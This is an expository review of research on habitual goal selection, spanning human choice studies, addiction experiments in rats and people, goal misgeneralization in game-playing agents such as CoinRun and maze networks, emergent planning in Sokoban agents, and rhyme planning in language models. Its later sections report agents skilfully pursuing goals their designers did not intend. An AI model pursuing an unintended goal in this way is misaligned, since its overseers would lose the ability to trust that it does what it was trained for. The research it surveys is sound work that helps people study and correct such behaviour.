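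Options can also come to mind for reasons other than cached value. Some of the dental patients probably searched their memories directly for soft, dry food, which would explain why suitability had some effect on their lists. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, conclude from a review of several fields that people by default consider actions that are likely as well as valuable. Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, go further and treat past value as one of many features that can guide the search. According to Nautilus' *Why did that come to mind*, value matters a good deal when people think of dinners, but less when they think of zoo animals. On this view, dinners were a favourable case for cached value. The result with months is harder to explain this way, because people thought of the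 valuable months even though the question did not involve value.

### Habit inside the search

A consideration set limits what a person plans about, but habit could also guide the planning itself. Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Habit Learning Guides Planning*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, that a planner has to decide when to plan, which possible futures to explore and how far to follow each one. They propose that habit learning determines all three. They derive this idea from a Bayesian model, which uses the rules of probability to combine what a person has already learned with new information. For example, someone planning a way through a maze might imagine the familiar turn first and follow it further than the others.

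The researchers tested one prediction of the model by having people plan routes through a maze, and report that people used what they had learned by habit much as the model predicts. This is encouraging but thin support, because the abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. *Habits of Mind* (2023) develops a related idea, in which a planner reuses familiar sequences of actions to search more efficiently, and shows the benefits on a construction puzzle similar to tangrams. In both accounts, habit affects which steps a person simulates, whereas in "plan until habit" a cached value stands in for the steps the person does not simulate.

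A guided search can miss options, just as a short list can. If a person spends all their planning time on the familiar turn, they may never imagine the shortcut. The maze results don't show that people store a value for each path. People might instead explore a path first because they have often taken it, and the abstract does not say which kind of habit the model uses.

### Choosing which potion to learn

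Past reward is a poor guide when a person is deciding what to learn, because the most useful thing to practise is often something they keep failing at. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, studied such decisions with an alchemy game that 175 students each played for 144 trials. On each trial, a student chose one of six potions and tried to brew it by adding two or four ingredients in the right order. A flask filled if the student succeeded and stayed empty otherwise. Students earned nothing for success, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes.

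A person trying to open a combination lock makes progress with each wrong combination, provided they don't try it again. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress, and measure it by the share of possible recipes that a person has yet to try:

L = 1 − (recipes tried / recipes possible)

L starts at 1, falls with each new attempt, and drops to 0 once the person finds the recipe. A potion that takes two of four ingredients has 12 possible recipes. After nine different failures, L is 0.25, and one of the three untried recipes must work. A stored average of success makes success look unlikely at this point. If it starts at 1/6, as in the researchers' models, and α = 0.2, nine failures reduce it to 0.02. Someone who chose by that average would probably give up on the potion just before finding its recipe.

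The students did not choose that way. The researchers compared models of how different influences combined to determine the choice of potion. The model that used past success and latent progress best described about 63% of students. A version that replaced latent progress with the usual measure, which registers progress only when results change, best described 12%, and a model with past success alone best described almost no one. On average, students were less likely to choose a potion if they had often succeeded in making it, and they favoured potions they had rarely managed to make and were close to solving.

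If each filled flask worked as a reward, Cushman and Morris's proposal would predict that people keep going back to potions they can already make. Eight of the 175 students did something like this, choosing a few potions again and again. They succeeded on 67% of trials when they could choose the potion, but only 46% in a final test that covered every potion. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a text version of the game. Most of the models favoured easy potions and repeated the same potion more than people did.

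Cached values could explain why people moved on from a solved potion if a full flask is rewarding only the first few times, because the average satisfaction from that potion would then fall. But they would not explain why people stayed with an unsolved potion through a run of failures, when it had given them no satisfaction. Aenugu's momentum also draws people to goals that are nearly complete. However, a player collecting tokens can see how full each suit is, while the alchemists had to work out their progress from the number of possible recipes and their memory of what they had tried.

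This limits the account of habitual goal selection more than the account of consideration sets, because all six potions were on the screen and students did not have to think of any. They had also never seen the potions before and spent only about half an hour with them, which left little time for a habit to form. Even the winning model partly resembles cached-value learning, because it updates its estimate of latent progress with the same running average that a model-free learner applies to reward. But it averages L instead of reward, and a person can compute L only by knowing how recipes work. Even a quick, stored estimate of which goal to pursue can therefore depend on a model of the task.

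## Drug seeking that is fixed in its goal and flexible in its means

Ballard and colleagues, citing a 2021 article by Vandaele and Ahmed, give the search for new ways to get drugs as an example of a goal habit. Someone addicted to heroin may have pursued the same goal every day for years, whereas students in the alchemy game had about half an hour to form a habit. The means of getting heroin can keep changing over that time, because the person has to find money, yesterday's dealer may have moved, and today's may charge a different price.

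The best-known theory linking addiction to habit does not easily explain this search. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes Robbins and Everitt's proposal that drug use becomes compulsive as goal-directed control weakens and stimulus-response habits take over. In these habits, a cue directly sets off a practised movement. This could explain how a smoker lights a cigarette without noticing, but not how someone raises money in a way they have never tried, because they have no practised movement for the cue to set off.

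Everitt applies the theory to seeking drugs as well as taking them, though a defender could limit it to taking and explain seeking as planning. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports that about 20% of rats kept responding for cocaine despite mild shocks after 100 days of taking it, though not after 40. In most such experiments, rats make the same response every day, which encourages a habit whether or not addiction requires one.

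### A new puzzle every day

In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) gave rats no fixed response to repeat from day to day. The chamber had a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose. Each day, the rats had to find out which of these to use, in what order and how many times. On day 15, they had to press the lever four times, which sounded a tone, and then turn the wheel twice. A second lever then slid out for five minutes, and each press on it delivered cocaine into a vein. After a 25-minute wait, the rat could try the same puzzle again, up to ten times a day. After any mistake, such as a fifth press on the first lever, the rat had to start the sequence again.

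Thirty-four rats did this for 20 days, as the puzzles grew from one response to five or six. If a rat had not solved the puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes, its next response brought out the cocaine lever anyway, so all the rats had similar access to cocaine. The rats improved during each day but began the next day no better than they had begun the one before. Even at the end of a day, only about 45% of their responses were correct. Yet they worked faster at the puzzles and took more cocaine as the weeks went on.

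The researchers tested the rats for addiction-like behaviour before and after the puzzles. In one test, each press delivered less cocaine as the session went on, so a rat had to press more to get its usual amount. In another, cocaine came with a shock that grew stronger every ten minutes. After the puzzles, the researchers also counted presses when no cocaine was available. Of the 15 rats that completed everything, five were in the top third on at least two of these three measures.

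| Measure | The five highest-scoring rats | The other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of work on the puzzles | Rose | No reliable change |
| Cocaine taken | Rose | No reliable change |
| Most effort spent to keep up the usual intake | Rose more | Rose |
| Strongest shock accepted | Rose | No reliable change |
| Intake when cocaine cost almost no effort | No reliable change | No reliable change |

After seven days without cocaine, a light that had accompanied the drug was enough to restart the pressing. The rate was about 150 presses an hour, which Singer and colleagues compare with 60 to 80 in more conventional procedures.

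The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singer and colleagues chose the five rats partly by their final scores. A group chosen that way will tend to show a larger rise even if some of the differences are due to chance. The stronger evidence is that seeking and intake rose across all 34 rats, and that both groups became willing to work harder for cocaine. The experiment shows that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without a fixed routine for getting the drug. It can't show that habits add nothing to addiction, because it had no group that earned cocaine on the same schedule with a fixed response.

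The brain results also count against the habit theory, under which control of drug seeking should pass from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Blocking dopamine in part of the ventral striatum made eight rats work less at the puzzles. Blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum of seven others did not reduce their work, and the lower of two doses increased it.

When Singer and colleagues presented this research, some listeners suggested that the rats had got into the habit of solving puzzles. The researchers reply that this confuses the everyday meaning of "habit" with the scientific one. But the suggestion is close to what Cushman and Morris propose. Each morning, a rat could choose the goal "get the cocaine lever out" by its cached value, then work out how to achieve it. The changing puzzles rule out a habit of movement but not a habit of choosing that goal.

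One part of the experiment bears on goal habits, but it used food instead of cocaine. Twelve other rats solved similar puzzles for banana-flavoured pellets for about 20 days. They worked less at the puzzle in a test without rewards when they had been allowed to eat their fill beforehand. A rat that chose food by cached value should have worked as hard as before, unless it had stored a separate value for food when full. So the pellets had probably not become a fully habitual goal. The researchers never devalued the cocaine, so the more important question of whether it had become a habitual goal remains open.

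### How a cue might select a goal

If people do choose drugs by habit, a cue such as a street corner or the logo on a packet may trigger the choice. A laboratory effect called outcome-specific Pavlovian-instrumental transfer suggests how this could work. Suppose a man learns that a left key earns crisps and a right key earns chocolate. Separately, with no keys to press, he learns that a blue light comes before crisps. When the light later comes on with both keys available, the man presses the left key more, even though no food is given.

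He has never pressed that key for food in blue light, so the light cannot have become a trigger for the movement. The light must influence him through the outcome it shares with the key. Transfer could therefore explain the first half of a goal habit, in which a context selects a goal.

If the light makes him choose crisps regardless of how much he values them, it should still do so after he has eaten too many. The evidence is mixed. In 2004, Peter Holland reported that a food cue still increased rats' responses for that food after he had paired the food with illness. Hogarth and Chase found something similar in smokers in 2011. Smoking beforehand or reading health warnings made people choose tobacco less often overall, but a tobacco cue still increased their choice of it.

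In 2010, however, Allman and colleagues had reported the opposite from a stock-market game in which people earned imaginary currencies. After one currency lost its value, people responded less to the symbols associated with it. In 2016, Eder and Dignath found that a cue for a drink stopped prompting people to seek it once the drink had become unpleasant. Differences in how strongly the rewards were devalued may explain part of the disagreement, since a smoker who has just had a cigarette may still want another.

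Even when transfer survives devaluation, it does not prove a goal habit. The light might bring crisps to mind because the two have occurred together, without any cached value for the goal. The man also gets the crisps by pressing a key he has already practised, so the experiment does not test whether he could plan a new route to them. A drug cue may also signal that the drug is easy to get, which gives a planner who wants the drug good reason to respond.

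In *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience*, Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers apply Cushman and Morris's idea to addiction more directly. They propose that possible targets compete for a person's attention, that past reward gives some an advantage, and that the winner becomes the goal of flexible planning. A man shopping for strawberries might notice the logo of his favourite beer and end up looking for the beer instead. He can still find it if the shop has moved it to another aisle.

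Their main evidence comes from eye movements. In an experiment they describe, people earned money by looking quickly at a diamond among several circles. One circle was coloured, and its colour showed whether the trial was worth 10 cents or 1 cent. Looking at that circle cancelled the payment, so it was best to ignore it. But people looked at it more often when its colour signalled 10 cents, which lost them more money. This bias persists for a time after rewards stop or change in value.

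Le Pelley and colleagues also describe a study of 683 people who tried to give up alcohol for a month. Those whose attention was captured more strongly by reward cues were less likely to succeed. This supports the first step of their account, but glancing at a coloured circle is very different from adopting a goal. It is also unclear whether drug cues have a stronger influence on people who are more dependent. Hogarth (2020) finds no reliable link between the severity of dependence and reactions to drug cues in a review of addiction research, *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*.

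### Perhaps the drug is worth that much

Hogarth offers a simpler explanation of why users keep finding new ways to get the drug. They expect a great deal from it, especially when distressed or in withdrawal, and they plan accordingly. At those times, the drug's expected value can outweigh a job, a family or an earlier decision to quit.

In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food, then smoked as much as they wanted. The researchers put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one, and tested their choices without giving rewards. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less often than before, as we would expect from people who plan deliberately. Those whose mood had worsened chose it more often, although they had just smoked. In another, drinkers read a positive or negative statement before each choice between alcohol and food. Negative statements increased the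 choice of alcohol among people who said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

Hogarth also counts 11 devaluation tests in human drug users and finds that only three support habit theory. In all three, the users who seemed habitual also knew less about how the task worked, so they may simply have paid less attention. This objection is reasonable, but the other eight tests are weaker evidence about drugs than they first appear. Only three of them devalued a drug, and all three used tobacco and tested young adult smokers. The rest devalued food, drinks or the avoidance of an electric shock. A separate review, *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, reports four studies in which more dependent users were no less sensitive to devaluation of the drug.

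These results also count against habitual goal selection, at least as a complete account. If smokers chose tobacco purely by cached value, reading a health warning should not make them choose it less, because they have not smoked a disappointing cigarette. But the tests presented both tobacco and food as options. Outside the laboratory, a smoker might think only of cigarettes, as people in the study by Morris and colleagues thought mainly of dinners they liked.

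Researchers also disagree about whether animals that keep seeking a drug despite shocks do so willingly or out of habit. Of 15 animal studies that Hogarth compares, 11 linked persistence through punishment to placing a higher value on the drug, which suggests that the animals were willing to accept the punishment to get it. But *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* reports a link between persistence and habit, using a method that devalues cocaine by satiety.

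In the wider argument over habit theory, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* that compulsion as animal researchers define it falls short of what clinicians see in patients. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that they overlook similarities between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and points out that they accept that drug-taking habits exist.

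Much of Hogarth's evidence for high drug value would look the same if the value were cached. More dependent users will pay more for drugs and choose them more often over other rewards, but a high stored average would produce both effects. The influence of mood is also ambiguous. A woman who has often found that wine improves a bad evening may have stored a high value for wine on bad evenings. She would then choose it when upset without predicting what it would do for her. The cached values in Cushman and Morris's proposal depend on the situation, which could include her mood.

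It is just as hard to infer a cached goal from a broken resolution. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, review the idea that people discount delayed rewards according to

V = A / (1 + kt)

Here A is the value of the reward if received immediately, t is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 per day, a drink on Friday is worth 5, and feeling well on Sunday is worth 12. On Monday, the drink is worth 5/5 = 1 and feeling well is worth 12/7 = 1.7, so the person resolves not to drink. On Friday, the drink is worth 5 and feeling well is worth 12/3 = 4, so they drink. They break Monday's resolution but choose what they value most on Friday. Story and colleagues add that cues and changes in bodily or emotional state, which the formula does not include, often trigger such lapses.

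### Separating an old value from a present one

An experiment on drug seeking has to change both the value of the drug and the way to get it, just as the woman's injured knee changed the value of going to the gym and the closed street changed how she could get there.

| What controls drug seeking | The drug loses its value | The usual route stops working | Both happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
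| A stimulus-response habit | Keeps making the old response | Keeps making the old response for a while | Keeps making the old response for a while |
| A goal chosen by cached value | Keeps seeking the drug | Finds a new route | Finds a new route to a drug no longer worth having |
| A goal valued now | Stops seeking the drug | Finds a new route | Stops seeking the drug |

The table assumes that the person or animal learned of the drug's lower value by some means other than seeking it and being disappointed. Each of the three accounts has a different entry in the last column.

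Vandaele and colleagues came close to showing a habit of choosing between goals. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes how they trained rats to choose repeatedly between cocaine and either water or saccharin, a sweetener. Rats that had free access to water before and during the session kept choosing water but often didn't drink it. This was unexpected because, as *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* notes, animals with a choice of rewards usually remain sensitive to the value of those rewards.

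Each reward had its own lever throughout, so the rats may have cached a value for water or, equally, for the lever that delivered it. The habit also favoured water or saccharin over cocaine. Vandaele and Ahmed pointed this out in their 2021 article, *Habit, choice, and addiction*, because a habit that keeps rats away from cocaine is an odd basis for a theory of addiction. They called for more experiments that test drug habits when animals have a choice and drug cues are present.

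Singer's procedure could provide the missing test. An experimenter could devalue cocaine for rats with weeks of puzzle experience, then give them a puzzle they had never seen and withhold the drug. Rats that choose cocaine for its current value should lose interest, while rats that choose it by cached value should work as hard as ever at the new puzzle. A second puzzle leading to food would show whether the treatment had made the rats less active in general. The experimenter could also give smokers a health warning and, at the same time, tell them that the tobacco and food keys had swapped places. Smokers with a goal habit would move to the new tobacco key. None of the experiments described here changed both the drug's value and the means of getting it.

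The role of distress needs a separate test. Hogarth emphasizes an experiment in which rats sought heroin more as soon as they entered withdrawal, before they could learn from a new dose how valuable it was in that state. If they had taken heroin during withdrawal before, they could have been relying on a cached value from those occasions. An increase in rats without that experience would be much harder to explain this way.

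## Game-playing agents that travel skilfully to the wrong goal

Researchers can change a goal, or the route to it, more freely in a computer game than in a clinic or a rat's cage. The games are played by agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from reward. In a new version of a game, an agent may still avoid every obstacle but head for a place where it gains nothing. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a different goal from the one it was meant to learn. It differs from incompetence, in which an agent gets stuck or dies on the way.

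### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent could practise on 100,000 different ones and had to learn to cope with obstacles in general. But in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

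When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles. During training, going to the coin and going to the end had always brought the same reward, so the reward did not favour the coin over the end. Going right may also have been easier to learn, since it does not require recognising a coin.

The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see coins would miss them. The original agent missed less often, which might suggest that it had learned something about coins. But in the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a retrained agent beat such a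 baseline by only 3.63%, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

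Very rare exceptions in training may not change what an agent learns. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, and training for a high average may never correct such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, which is the gap between the reward an agent receives in a level and the most it could have received there. The agent that always runs right has the largest possible regret in the one odd level. The paper proves that agents can misgeneralize when they come close to the best average reward, but not when they come close to the smallest worst-case regret. In simple grid games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always produce the ideal behaviour.

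### Is running right a habit?

The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate, which resembles a cached value, was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But the actor does not use the critic's estimate during play, and the two had learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the agent had simply learned to go right, rather than to look up the most valuable place and head for it, as a person would in Cushman and Morris's account.

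The agent is not much like an overtrained rat either, because the coin never lost its value and the agent had stopped learning before the test. More runs could not have corrected it. In *CoinRun*, an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without receiving any reward there, did learn to pursue the coin.

Another of Langosco's games is a closer parallel with people. The agent collects keys and earns reward only by using them to open chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys may have become a goal in much the same way that the journalist's early goals can gain value from the rewards they lead to.

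Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. For any path τ, they compare p_agt(τ), its average probability across many possible goals, with p_dev(τ), its average probability across policies that need not have a goal. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They tried the test on artificial paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The test uses only behaviour, so an agent can pass it without planning. They say explicitly that their work does not show that the agents carry out any optimisation of their own.

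### Cheese or corner

The same researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) then tested the network with cheese anywhere in the maze. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the top-right corner in others.

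To find out what made the difference, they ran the network in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The network was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner in a straight line, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most informative. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

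It is odd that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters, because an agent that plans its route should respond to the number of steps, not to a distance that ignores walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, as a cue might in a person. They are justifiably less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the straight-line effect was absent in three and reversed in one, whereas the other two distances had effects in the same direction in all 13.

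During training, the network never had to choose between going to the corner and going to cheese far from the corner. Its behaviour at the decision square is therefore an example of untrained-for selection, in which some process determines which goal an agent pursues even though training never rewarded or tested that choice.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised only one of the 32,768 activations, in one of those eleven channels, the network often went to the matching spot in the maze instead of the real cheese. It still found its way between the walls, so the edit had changed its destination without damaging its route-finding.

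This control was only partial. The agent was harder to steer to spots far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal or only its information. The raised activation may have acted as a false sighting of cheese. Similarly, if the woman on her way to the gym were told that it had moved across town, she would take a new route, but still to exercise. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network ignore the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did nothing.

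A similar vector for the corner is a slightly better candidate for a change of goal. Adding it drew the network more strongly to the top right, and the researchers could also subtract the cheese vector to get both effects at once. However, they made the corner vector by opening a path to the extreme top right, so it too might carry information about the maze.

### Preferences that nobody trained

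In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this preference to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its target. Retraining the agent with a different random seed, which alters only the chance elements of training, could change the preference.

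Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across 108 agents. They trained each agent in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of these agents, 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. The training mazes had contained only one object, so the agents had never had to choose between two.

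The agents nevertheless chose consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose by the softmax rule, which makes it more likely to choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco's result. Brown and Young attributed this to the kind of network they used, but Langosco also used a convolutional network, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

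Earlier goals also left a mark. To explain how, Brown and Young use a model in which every colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed target. Suppose that all values start at 0, the target is 1, and all features learn equally fast:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
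| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The red plus is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Red and the plus shape share the remaining 0.5, so the shape gains only half of what it would have gained if the agent had trained only on the red plus. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage affects it. At the end, the red cross is worth 1.25 and the red plus 1, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

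In the full model, the values of some features can be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Across 298 agents, including some trained with a second object that earned nothing, the full model predicted choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order may matter less than the worked example suggests. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness if seeds can change preferences, though comparing so many similar agents partly makes up for it.

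The values in this model depend on past reward, much like cached goal values. But Brown and Young inferred them from the agents' choices and did not look for them inside the networks, so the agents may behave as though they had a value for each goal without storing one.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

An agent could get through a maze by planning a route or by reacting to walls and openings in ways that worked before. The training method does not determine which it does. In model-free training, the designers give the agent no model of the game and adjust its network according to reward. The network may still learn to predict the results of its moves and use those predictions to plan.

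Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model-free agent can learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Their agent runs its network three times before every move and carries its internal state from one move to the next. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on them.

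The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's activations for a single square and predict whether the agent would push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that were given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. In some levels it also changed which target it would push a box to. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five moves before starting.

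To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. The success rate depended on which of the network's three layers they edited:

| Edit | Edits based on the probes | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Make it push a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

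In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a separately trained network of the same design. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so the circling seems to give it time to plan.

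Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, in the sense of producing several plans, evaluating each and picking the best. They could not find any representation of a plan's value, but had low confidence in this conclusion.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same network, found that individual channels hold the plan. A channel for "right", for example, is active at the squares from which a box will move right. Learned connections extend each route square by square, matching how moves change positions, and so form part of a model of the game. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing what the 59 route channels had carried over from earlier moves cut the share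 of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

This partly reconciles the two views. The network does compare alternatives, but piece by piece as it builds a route, without first scoring complete plans. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probing method to newer Sokoban agents. A shallower network planned less within each move but seemed to compensate by continuing its plan over the next few moves.

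### Has one agent shown both?

No one has shown that any of these agents both selects its goal by incidental cues and plans how to reach it. The CoinRun agent and the maze network pursue unintended goals skilfully, but the experiments did not test whether they plan. The Sokoban agents do plan, but they pursue the goal their designers intended.

The way a Sokoban agent matches boxes to targets comes closest to combining habitual goal selection with deliberate planning. The agent can choose among several targets and revise its choice, but training rewarded good choices, with a point for each box in place and ten more for finishing the level. The agent also doesn't seem to choose a target first and then plan a route, as it would in habitual goal selection. In the 2024 study, editing the network's representation of the next target had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases, compared with 49.3%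 for the directions of the boxes. The later analysis found that the agent takes whichever route connects to a target first, so the choice of target may result from the planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues found one small mismatch between the reward and what the network had learned. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but the activations along a route do not reflect its length. The agent still favours short routes because they connect sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through reasoning of its own, and describe the mismatch as benign.

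The maze network may also plan. It has no memory from one move to the next, but Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that also lacks such memory. Researchers could use similar probes to look for plans in the maze network. They could also train a Sokoban agent on levels where the targets always lie in one corner, then move the targets. If routes inside the network still grew backward from the empty corner, the agent would be planning toward the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that such an agent could do worse with a better model of the world, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

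## Language models whose goals are set by context

Each game-playing agent learned from the rewards of a single game. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, can pursue a different goal in every conversation because its goal depends on its context. The context is all the text the model has to work from, and may include an instruction, half a poem, or a record of what other agents have done. Comparing these cases with habitual goal selection requires asking what triggered the goal, whether training ever rewarded or tested that choice, and whether the model finds another way to reach the goal when something blocks its first approach.

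### A rhyme chosen before the line

The smallest example is a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one word at a time, so it could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. To find out, the researchers built an approximation of the network that was easier to interpret, using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits.

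The sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate last words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The rabbit features then promoted the language of comparison, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model ended on "habit" much more often, and the rest of the line changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Editing these features had an effect only at the line break.

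Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line is fluent and leads naturally to its last word, but it doesn't rhyme with the first. This is good evidence that the model can write toward a word it has already selected. It may not always do so, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed such features in the others.

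Here a sound triggered the goal. Nothing in the experiment suggests that "rabbit" came up because it had led to high reward before, so the example shows a goal retrieved by association, without a cached value. The model also had two candidates available before writing, which resembles a consideration set.

Training probably favoured choosing a rhyme early, although nobody set out to teach it. Poets write toward their rhymes, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will be better at predicting the words before it. Even if the choice of "rabbit" over "habit" in an unfamiliar poem is new, rhyme planning is therefore a weak example of a model selecting a goal without having been trained to.

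The model clearly adapts the rest of the line when its planned final word changes. A different test would keep the planned word the same but block the model's usual way of reaching it. For example, researchers could leave the "rabbit" features alone but start the second line with "His hunger was a powerful", and see whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

### Looking back at the rhyme

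Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same ability in 23 models that anyone can download. They measured how a model's activity differed, on average, between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended on the new rhyme about as often as it would normally have rhymed with the first line.

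The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. In one example, the second line began "Soaring above" and continued "where true joy will sing", but after the edit it continued "bathed in a golden light". To test whether such words prepare the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance for both edited and unedited lines.

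Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters. But in most of the models, the edit worked well only at the last word of the first line. An edit there may simply make the model process that line as though it ended in "light", much as raising an activation in the maze network may have given that network false information about where the cheese was. If so, the edit changed the model's information and doesn't show that the model had already chosen a goal.

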